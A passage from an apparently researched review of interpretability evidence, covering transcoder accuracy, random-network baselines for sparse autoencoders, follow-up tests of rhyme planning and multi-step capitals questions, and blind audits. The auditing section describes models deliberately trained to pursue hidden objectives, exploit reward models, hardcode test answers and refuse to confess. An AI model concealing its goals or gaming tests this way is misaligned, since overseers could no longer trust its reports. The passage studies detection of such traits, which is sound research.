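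The prompt filter excluded words that the original model predicted incorrectly or with at least 80 percent confidence, which could have raised or lowered the 50 percent figure. Excluding the easy words probably lowered the agreement, because even a rough copy can predict a word that the original is nearly certain of, but excluding the original's mistakes may have raised it if the copy has trouble reproducing them.

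### Whether the graph predicts the effects of interventions

A transcoder could reproduce a model's activity accurately but compute it in a different way. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the activity of later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graphs had assigned to each pair of features. The average Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical, was 0.72, so features that the graphs rank as influential usually have large effects.

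As in the case studies, some of this agreement is nearly automatic because the average includes direct effects. It also includes longer chains, where a graph is more likely to be wrong. The researchers also had to choose which layers to intervene in, and they call their choice arbitrary. In a related test, also on 20 prompts, they compared ways of predicting how much a feature affects the output. Influence through all paths predicted this best, followed by direct edges alone. Both were better predictors than the feature's activity.

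The least favourable results come from a broader test on the 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the activity at one token in both the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the resulting changes at every later layer. One layer after the disturbance, the cosine similarity between the two changes was around 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

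The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The directions diverged gradually, while the sizes could diverge so much that the researchers call the effect catastrophic. Larger dictionaries reproduced the model's ordinary activity better, but they were slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes diverge because the local replacement model freezes the factors that the original model uses to rescale its activity.

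Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with the success of their interventions in the case studies. Part of the explanation may be that those interventions are much coarser. They usually change whole groups of features and check only the direction of the effects, whereas a graph in principle predicts the effect of changing any feature at any layer. They conclude that their descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level but have considerable room for improvement. The inaccuracy matters most for long chains of reasoning, because the graph is least reliable several layers after a change.

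Another problem, found in a sample of connections, is that a strong connection in the weights may do nothing in practice. Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features of the 18-layer model that were active on addition problems and calculated the fixed weights connecting them to all other features. They then checked about 150 million tokens to see which pairs were ever active together. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant share connected features that were never active together. They call the evidence suggestive, since the relevant texts might be missing from the tokens they checked.

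### Most of the averages come from the small model

Lindsey and colleagues' case studies are about Haiku, but most of the averages over random prompts are for the 18-layer model. A dash in the table means that Ameisen and colleagues give no figure.

| Measurement | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
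| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Same next word without corrections | 50% | – |
| Graph scores on 260 sampled prompts | Plotted | – |
| Similarity of changes one layer later | About 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the test | – |

They do not say which model the correlation of 0.72 comes from.

Haiku's transcoder has three times as many features as the 18-layer model's and uses more of them per token, but its error is nearly twice as large. The two errors are not strictly comparable, because the researchers trained Haiku's transcoder partly on data from the model's later training, which the 18-layer model never had. Still, a less accurate transcoder probably gives error nodes more influence, so Haiku's graphs may not score as well on random prompts. They could also do better in some respects, since Haiku's features are often richer.

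Critics had complained about chosen examples and about small models. Anthropic has answered each complaint separately, with random prompts on a research model and chosen prompts on a production model. It has published random samples of features from production models, but not graphs for random prompts on those models. The team limited its sample to 260 because graphs take a lot of resources to make, and they presumably take more for Haiku. But nobody has to spend hours interpreting each graph to compute the scores, so limited resources are a weaker excuse here than for the case studies.

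### Scores for networks that have learned nothing

Even on a random sample, a high score can mislead if a network that has learned nothing would score just as high. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by comparing trained models with networks that have random weights. They used models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models.

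The group, based at the University of Bristol, trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models and on several randomised versions. In one version, it replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, it used the weights from before training. It then picked 100 random features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, describe them.

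To score a description, Llama received passages with certain tokens marked and predicted whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score is the chance that it rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For the study's largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped.

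One control did score near chance. In it, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the other high scores depend on words having consistent vectors. In a randomised network, a given word usually still enters as the same vector, and the layers transform it in a consistent way, so an SAE can find a feature that activates on a single word. "The word Tuesday" accurately describes such a feature even though the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays.

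Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. They used the entropy H = −Σpᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the feature's activity on token i. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features were becoming more abstract. In randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. The trained models therefore do have different features, although the standard score does not detect the difference.

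Some evidence points the other way. Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew, so the one-layer result is weak evidence that the scores would do the same for production models. Other researchers found that SAEs extract much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from chess because many of its meaningful concepts are rare, and SAEs are designed to find things that are rarely active. They also grant that a random network performs a simple kind of computation, which an SAE might be describing correctly.

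The result affects how much one can conclude from the random features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues compared them with neurons but did not train an SAE on a randomised Sonnet. A high score shows that a description predicts when a feature is active, but the feature could still be a detector for one word. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to the bridge in several languages and changed what the model talked about, which a feature from a random network should not do. But the researchers had chosen that feature, and they report no such tests on the 100 random ones.

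The sort and contrastive tests do not solve this problem. A feature that responds only to the word "photosynthesis" would pass both, because its top examples all contain the word and the sentence without the concept would probably omit it. High automated scores for other companies' features would need the same comparison with a random network. For example, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied GPT-4 in 2024 with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active features on each token. Heap and colleagues mostly used the same design.

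*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reverses the experiment by keeping the trained language model and making part of the SAE random. In one baseline, the directions that the SAE reads stay frozen at their random starting values. A partly frozen version explained as much of the variance as a fully trained SAE of the common type, and only 6 percent less than the fully trained version of its own design. If an SAE can reproduce a model's activity this well while learning so little, accurate reproduction is weak evidence that the SAE's features are the ones the model uses. The study also compares the SAEs on how interpretable their features are, how well a few features can identify a concept, and whether changing features has the intended effect on the model.

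## Wider tests of the published examples

To learn how often a published mechanism, such as the Texas step between Dallas and Austin, occurs on other prompts, researchers have to look for it on many prompts or in many models, because random samples of features and graphs do not show this. Since 2025, several groups have done so for two of Anthropic's best-known examples, the capitals question and the planned rhyme. Others have tried the method behind these examples, or a similar one, on text that nobody wrote as a demonstration.

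### A hundred capitals

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) extended the Dallas example to 100 prompts on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Fifty prompts ask for the capital of a US state, one for each state, and fifty ask for the capital of a country. Each prompt names only a place inside the state or country. For example, given "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is", the model has to get from Birmingham to Alabama and then to Montgomery.

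Annotating 100 graphs by hand would take weeks, so Patel and colleagues gave the job to GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The model first describes each feature based on five texts that activate it and the words it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions into supernodes, starting with the 50 most influential features, and finally merges duplicates and drops groups that seem irrelevant. This costs about five cents per graph.

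GPT-5 mini produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country on 97 of the 100 prompts. The researchers checked the other three by hand. Two of the graphs contained features for the intermediate step, but GPT-5 mini had failed to group them. The third contained no such features after pruning.

The researchers then intervened in Gemma itself. Switching off the intermediate supernode lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling the supernode's strength raised it. Both effects occurred whether Gemma had originally answered the prompt correctly or not, so a model can take the intermediate step and still give the wrong capital. The changes were milder than in the original Dallas experiments.

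A random sample with 97 successes in 100 would give a 95 percent interval of roughly 91 to 99 percent. The interval applies only to prompts of the same kind. Since the test already covers every US state, it mainly indicates what to expect with other cities and countries.

The test provides little evidence about other kinds of prompt, because the researchers modelled the task on a case where the method had already worked. They also used a model in which others had already found the Texas step. Every prompt has the same grammar and one easily named intermediate step. The instructions to GPT-5 mini also suit this task, since they favour a specific label, such as one city or one state, over a broad category, and give "say California" as an example of a good name. The test therefore supports a claim about how common the result is among questions like the Dallas one, which the original example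 could not, but such questions are a tiny part of what people ask a language model.

Addition gave a very different result. Anthropic had found that Haiku adds along two parallel routes, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its exact last digit. Patel and colleagues ran the same procedure on about 200 sums with two- and three-digit numbers. Only 12 of the 1,885 supernode names in the Gemma graphs referred to any arithmetic mechanism, according to a language model that classified them. Most of the rest referred to digits and symbols in the question or to numbers Gemma might output next.

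These supernodes nevertheless did well on an automated interpretability test. Given a supernode's description and ten features, a language model picked out the feature that belonged to it 87 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. The researchers concluded that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, as a group called "digit 4" is, and not whether it reveals anything about how the model adds. The test cannot show whether the labels were too crude to reveal the two routes or Gemma-2-2B adds in a different way from Haiku.

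### What automatic annotation adds

Automatic grouping makes it possible to count because a program applies the same instructions to all 100 graphs, whereas a person expecting a particular mechanism may draw the boxes more generously. Other researchers can also rerun the program.

GPT-5 mini received only written descriptions of the features, the prompt and Gemma's three most likely next words, whereas ADAG uses the influence between components and probe prompting uses responses to varied prompts. GPT-5 mini had no information about which layer or word a feature came from, or which other features it influenced, so two features with similar descriptions could be put in one box even if they did different jobs.

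Patel and colleagues compared their automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. In the ten-feature test, a language model found the right feature 67 percent of the time for the human groups, 81 percent for automatic groups of similar size, and 22 percent for randomly formed groups. The order stayed the same with two other models as judges. The comparison favours the automatic groups because GPT-5 mini had formed them from feature descriptions, and the test measures whether the descriptions match. People may also have grouped features by their connections, which the test does not take into account.

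ADAG also makes wide testing easier because it can build graphs from a model's own neurons, without training a transcoder first. But neurons are harder to label. On the 100 capitals prompts, GPT-5 mini placed 60 percent of the transcoder features in supernodes but only 22 percent of the neurons. For the prompt about Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the transcoder features but not among the neurons.

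Automation moves the researcher's judgement into the instructions, which in this case run to several pages and include rules for discarding groups about grammar or sentence structure. A researcher could still rewrite the instructions until the results look good. But the final version is public and applies to every graph, so readers can at least see which choices the researchers made and test the effect of changing them.

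### Two interesting graphs from a thousand

When annotation takes little effort, researchers can also search for mechanisms they have not thought of. In a first attempt, Patel and colleagues made 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences cut off in the middle, and included the preceding sentence for half of them.

The researchers kept a candidate prompt only if Gemma's top prediction was the actual next word, Gemma gave that word a probability of at most 80 percent, and the word was not punctuation or a common function word such as "the". Only a few percent of the candidates passed. These filters remove dull cases, much as Anthropic's filter did for its 260 random prompts, but they also remove every case where the model's top prediction was wrong.

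GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model, then rated each annotated graph from 1 to 10 on five qualities, including hidden intermediate steps, parallel lines of computation and unexpected mechanisms. The researchers used the ratings to choose ten graphs to read themselves, and found two of them interesting.

One of the two graphs comes from a sentence about a highway that, after leaving a city, "begins to follow the North". Gemma continues with "Fork", and the graph contains several groups of features for rivers and streams, although the text has not mentioned water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", and they suggest that it was planning ahead. A simpler possibility is that "North Fork" is usually the name of a river, so river features help predict "Fork" whether or not the model is planning ahead. The other graph shows separate groups of features for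 several Academy Award categories, all active at once when Gemma predicts the word after "Best".

This does not mean the method has a success rate of 2 in 1,000, because nobody read the other 990 graphs. Some of them may contain equally interesting mechanisms that GPT-5.4 overlooked, and many more may be understandable but dull. For example, a graph in which "Paris" features lead to "France" would show that the method worked, but it would count as a failure in this search.

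Two in ten is how often the researchers agreed with the ratings among highly rated graphs that GPT-5.4 had helped to pick out, so it isn't the success rate either. To estimate the share of interesting graphs, they would also have to read a random sample of the other 990. If they read 100 of those and found three interesting ones, they could estimate about 30 among the 990, or roughly 3 percent of all the graphs once the first two are included. To estimate how often the method works, they would need to check whether each graph explains the prediction correctly, rather than whether it is interesting.

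Ranking graphs by how interesting they are automates the selection that Casper complained about. The instructions to GPT-5.4 cite Anthropic's published findings, including the hidden Texas step, as examples of what deserves a high score, and reserve low scores for mechanisms that a person would have guessed. The search is therefore likely to return graphs that resemble those findings. This suits Patel and colleagues' stated aim of finding hypotheses. They also report how many graphs they started with and how they narrowed them down, which most collections of case studies do not.

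### Looking for planned rhymes in other models

The rhyming example, in which Haiku seemed to plan the word "rabbit" before starting the line, has had more follow-up than any other. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the plan?*, 2026) described the original evidence as "a small number of persuasive examples" from one closed model, which outsiders could not reproduce.

An earlier study had given Gemma-2-2B the same prompt, about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it, and the model replied, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) searched for features that promoted a word later in the output, where suppressing the feature early would remove that word and change the words leading up to it. They found none. Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last moment, so Gemma seems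 to have improvised its rhyme.

Besides that one poem, the group tested programming on the first 60 problems that Gemma solved correctly from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises. In one problem, Gemma had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. As Gemma predicted a comma, a feature was already promoting the "1" needed several tokens later to select that element. When the researchers suppressed the feature, Gemma closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

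Nainani and colleagues classified 13 of the 60 tasks (22 percent) as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 got neither label. Some cases were ambiguous because the later word already appeared in the prompt, or because suppressing the feature made Gemma write nonsense. Planning accounted for 54 percent of the labelled tasks, and would account for 82 percent of all tasks if every unlabelled one involved planning.

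Even some of the 13 are questionable. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, the supposed plan for a "2" in the formula began in Gemma's first layer, on the word "find" in the instructions. Suppressing a feature there may change how the model reads the task, as well as remove any plan for the answer.

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on many more models. They tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 1,050 opening lines in ten rhyme families and 500 questions. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they changed its activity x at a single token at the end of the first line:

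x′ = x + 1.5(μ₂ − μ₁)

μ₁ is the model's average activity at that position in lines with the original rhyme, and μ₂ is its average activity in lines with the new rhyme. In most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly.

The steering also changed the middle of the line. To measure this, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. For example, they tested whether a model given "And stood for years, enduring every" would still choose "trick" without seeing the line it was meant to rhyme with. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that they had chosen earlier words to lead to it. In the tests that used questions, steering a model from "whale" to "elephant" made it more likely to write "an" before the noun. Maar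 and colleagues call implicit planning universal, but their result of 23 out of 23 is a count of models and does not give the share of poems in which a model plans.

Two further studies found much less planning because they required more evidence for it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) traced feature circuits in five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. It counted a model as planning only if the model internally represented a later word, and that representation caused it both to write the word and to prepare for it. Ameisen is also first author of Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, so one of the method's developers helped conduct this test.

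The tests found planning in short sentences. When asked what to call someone who handles financial records, the 14-billion-parameter model activated features for "accountant" and therefore wrote "an". It chose "an" more than 80 percent of the time when "an" was correct, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Switching the planning features off made correct answers with "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had failed. Given 985 opening lines of couplets, however, the larger models rhymed more than half the time but seldom planned far ahead. Their circuits tracked the rhyme and when the line was about to end, but did not build the line toward a chosen word.

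Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where a model stores the rhyme while it writes the second line. They first used probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a piece of information in a model's activity. In the largest models of all three families they studied, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, where Haiku's "rabbit" features had been active.

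They then tested whether the models used this information by copying the activity at the line break of one poem into a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme in up to 63 percent of attempts. It had almost no effect in any other model, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although copying the activity at the last word of the first line worked well. Those models apparently keep attending to the word they have to rhyme with. The main figures come from only five pairs of poems, with 20 attempts each, and the 95 percent interval for Gemma runs from 48 to 78 percent.

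| Study | Models (parameters) | Evidence required | Result for rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | A feature for a later word that also shapes the words before it | None in one poem |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | Steering at the end of the first line changes the rhyme and the words leading to it | Present in all 23 |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | An internal plan causes both the later word and a context that fits it | Seldom far ahead |
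| Ma and Rui | Three families, up to 70 billion | Changing the activity at the line break changes the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B |

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. For the other models, their evidence comes from steering at the last word of the first line. A model could respond to that steering by attending to the new rhyme sound and choosing suitable words as it generates the second line, without having selected "rabbit" in advance. Whether this counts as planning depends partly on how planning is defined.

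Anthropic reported planned-word features in about half of its poems and showed with interventions that Haiku used them in the report's main example. The evidence that Haiku used them in the other poems is weaker, because the probes show that a model can hold information about a rhyme at the line break and make almost no use of it there. Anthropic also did not examine the last word of the first line, so Haiku may rely on both positions, as Gemma-2-9B does.

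### Explaining mistakes on standard benchmarks

Capitals and couplets are still tasks that researchers chose because they expected to find something. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started instead from the mistakes that models make on four standard benchmarks. They mostly studied Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and used the 4-billion-parameter version for GAIA2, a test of AI agents whose prompts average more than 12,000 tokens.

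Their method traces influence back from the output, as an attribution graph does, but does not use features. They find the first wrong token in an answer and a better token that the model could have written there, then take the difference between the model's scores for the two:

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong) − ℓ(better)

They divide this difference among the words of the prompt and show the result as a heat map. If the heat map is unhelpful, they build a graph of how the influence passed through the layers.

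In one case, the user asked for a Shakespearean travel plan without commas, but the model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The heat map shows that the word "commas" in the instructions did almost nothing to make that comma less likely. In a larger version of the model, the same word clearly made the comma less likely, which suggests that the smaller model failed to take the instruction into account.

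Tan and colleagues excluded most mistakes from this stage. They analysed a mistake only if replacing one token put the answer back on a correct path and the model had clearly preferred the wrong token (Δℓ above 1).

| Benchmark | Skill tested | Mistakes collected | Share clean enough to analyse |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% |
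| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% |

Usually, the obstacle was that no single replacement token would correct the answer. The researchers applied the rule to every case, whether or not they liked the explanation, so it is not cherry-picking. But it still selects mistakes that depend on one word and mostly excludes errors that build up over several steps of reasoning.

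Heat maps alone revealed the problem in most of the clean cases from IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. A closer analysis covered 57 clean cases from the three benchmarks other than GAIA2, and the heat map gave a clue in 34 of them, or 60 percent. If about a fifth of mistakes are clean and heat maps explain 60 percent of those, they explain roughly 12 percent of all mistakes, and the graphs explain some more.

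Mathematics had the largest share of clean cases but the worst explanations. Many of the mistakes remained unclear even with a graph. In one, the model correctly began writing 1.0175 to the power of 20 as 1.4, but then wrote 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. Knowing which words influenced that digit does not explain how the model calculated the power.

Whether a case counted as explained also depended on who judged it. Two people labelled the cases independently and initially agreed on 71 percent of the IFEval cases, 50 percent of the MATH cases and 47 percent of the EvalPlus cases. After discussing the categories, they agreed on 88 percent of a set of EvalPlus cases. The low initial agreement suggests that Anthropic's one-in-four estimate needs a similar check.

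Some evidence does not depend on these judgements. In 60 randomly chosen mistakes, hiding the words the method ranked as most influential always made the model abandon the wrong token, and this took fewer than two words on average. A simpler ranking method needed 3.7 words on average and failed in a few cases. The better method therefore finds words that matter to the mistake, although abandoning the wrong token does not guarantee a right answer.

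### The size of the models

These studies applied the most detailed methods to the smaller models. The 1,000 graphs and the search for planning in Python programs both used a model with 2 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen describe theirs as the largest study of feature circuits on open models so far, and it covers models of up to 14 billion parameters. The studies of larger models relied on steering, probes and copied activity, which do not require training a transcoder. Maar and colleagues note that training a cross-layer transcoder takes days on an expensive chip, even for a model of modest size.

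Wide tests have mostly used small models, and work on large models has mostly consisted of case studies, but there are partial exceptions. The steering tests used the same large set of opening lines on models of 27 and 32 billion parameters as on the small ones. Ma and Rui tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, though their main experiment used only five pairs of poems. Anthropic's random samples from production models are another partial exception. None of these is a large test of attribution graphs on a production model.

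Results from small models do not necessarily hold for larger ones. Planning was more common in larger Qwen-3 models, so its absence from a poem by Gemma-2-2B is weak evidence against planning in Haiku. But size is not the only factor, since Llama-3.1-70B made almost no use of the line break and the much smaller Gemma-3-27B did use it. Results on the 97 capitals prompts likewise cannot show how often Haiku uses the state as an intermediate step. Anthropic could test Haiku directly for both behaviors, because the 100 capitals prompts and the 1,050 opening lines are public.

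## Tests in which the task was fixed in advance

Most of the wider tests used tasks that researchers already expected to suit the method, such as questions about capitals. Fixing the task before the analysis, or letting someone else choose it, removes this selection. If a method works on one task in ten, a researcher who tries 20 tasks and publishes the best result has an 88 percent chance of finding a success to report. With a single task set by someone else, the chance is 10 percent, and everyone sees the failure if the method doesn't work. Casper asked for predetermined edits for this reason.

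These tests usually have a known answer too, so success does not depend on whether the analyst finds an explanation satisfying. Some researchers train a hidden trait into a model and ask others to find it. Others use labelled data to compare interpretability methods with simpler baseline methods.

### One model and four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known blind test and published it in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to give whatever answers would score highly with a reward model, the program that grades answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it.

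Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were one of several techniques used in the experiment. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits teams with identifying the objective by inspecting active features. This is better evidence than a hand-picked example because the teams did not choose what to find, but it does not show that they needed SAEs. In a later online discussion, Marks wrote that semantic search, which looks for text by meaning, was a good baseline in the same experiment. He took this to mean that people can understand training data without interpretability more easily than he had realised.

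Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19 to 99 percent. All four teams also studied the same model, so the result is weak evidence about other hidden traits. Researchers cannot repeat the experiment with the same people because they now know the answer.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train each version not to confess.

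The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most configurations it also had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per model.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools used a second AI to write many varied prompts and collect the results, without examining the model's internals. They raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. The interpretability tools did worse. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model, and steering the model toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because the model then produced false admissions of faults.

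Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the results depended on how they had trained the model. Interpretability tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the stronger training, the tools lowered average success by between 3 and 4 percentage points. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points.

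On one model in this benchmark, which was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. On its own, this comparison would make SAEs look very useful. Sheshadri and colleagues present it as a case study, but they also report the poor overall result for SAEs and that two of the prompting tools reached 15 of 16 on the same model.

The benchmark measures the tool and the agent together. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. SAEs revealed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent might have investigated those features. Sheshadri and colleagues also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, so only the other 44 were new tests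 of those tools.

### Whether planted traits are too easy to find

When researchers add a trait to a model through brief, narrow training, they may leave traces that a naturally acquired trait would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 such models before and after this training. The difference revealed the subject of the training even on apparently unrelated text, and an agent with interpretability tools did much better than agents without them. The paper concludes that the traces are artificially strong and recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible.

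Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters by training 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. The success of the interpretability tools still varied greatly. Quirks were often harder to find when the group worked them into a stage of the model's original training, which is more realistic. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's answers. The group got so little valid signal from SAEs that it left them out of its main results.

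Poor training can also make a trait unrealistically hard to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a model that decides whether to buy a car. Its developers had trained it to answer only "yes" or "no", so it gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. Auditors did worse on it than on a retrained version. Success rates on planted traits may therefore overestimate or underestimate how often auditors would find natural ones.

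### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs were useful for detecting when a user is asking a model for something harmful. This task can be described without mentioning interpretability. They chose it because people care about it and because they thought SAEs might have an advantage.

The baseline was a linear probe trained directly on the model's internal activity, while the SAE probes used one or a few features. The group trained both kinds on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. Some test prompts contained jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) absent from the training set. The researchers expected SAE probes to perform better on the new prompts, because a probe with only a few meaningful features should be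 less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

On the new prompts, the linear probe had a 99.9 percent chance of scoring a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 features fit the training prompts but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

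SAEs did help Smith and colleagues notice a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was a feature that responded to question marks, which separated the two sets only because the harmful set contained no questions. Fixing such flaws probably helped the linear probe as well. After this negative result and several others, they made basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool.

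Marks objected that the task was a poor test of SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split a model's activity perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might not work better on new prompts than an ordinary probe. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Both agreed that researchers could choose better tasks. Fixing a task in advance prevents researchers from dropping it after a failure, but the task may still be unfair. Smith and colleagues also cautioned that one success may not carry over to "less cherry-picked cases", and that one failure may come from a task that did not suit SAEs.

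Using more tasks reduces this problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 sets of labelled text originally collected for other purposes, such as telling whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each set, they picked the probe that did best on one part of the data and measured its accuracy on another. They did this once with only ordinary probes to choose from and once with SAE probes added.

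The procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. SAEs also brought no average gain when training examples were scarce or unbalanced. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that if they had tried many SAEs and kept the one with the best final test result, they could have wrongly concluded that SAEs were better. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a blog post about the project, they write that they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs" until they found a strong baseline.

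### Five hundred concepts per layer

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test of turning features up, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. It sampled 500 concepts from a public list of SAE feature labels for each of four layers, two in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and two in the 9-billion-parameter one. It scored every method on the full sample, including the concepts on which the method failed, except for further training of the whole model, which it tried on only 20 concepts to save resources.

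For steering, each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, and an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0. A separate test measured how well each method detects a concept in text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

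| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows suggest that bad labels caused much of the failure in detection, since the SAEs often had a suitable feature under a different label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels contributed to the failure. But choosing features by their detection performance did not improve steering.

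Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that a feature that detects a concept in the input often doesn't make the model talk about that concept. They amplified each feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," measured whether its associated words became more likely, and discarded features with little effect.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
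| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of the gain came from rerunning the test. To explain the different scores, they suggest that they may have sampled different instructions or that the language model's ratings are unstable. Compared with their own rerun, the filter raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31.

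The filter also removes concepts from the test. In a separate sample of Gemma features, a threshold one tenth as strict already discarded about 60 percent of the features. LoRA and prompting are still scored on the full list of concepts, while SAEs are scored only on their better ones.

A second reply, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), has a similar problem. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features with tags from Stack Exchange forum posts, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches. On several forums, SAE steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. But the LoRA score came from AxBench's original list of concepts, and the new concepts seem to have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them.

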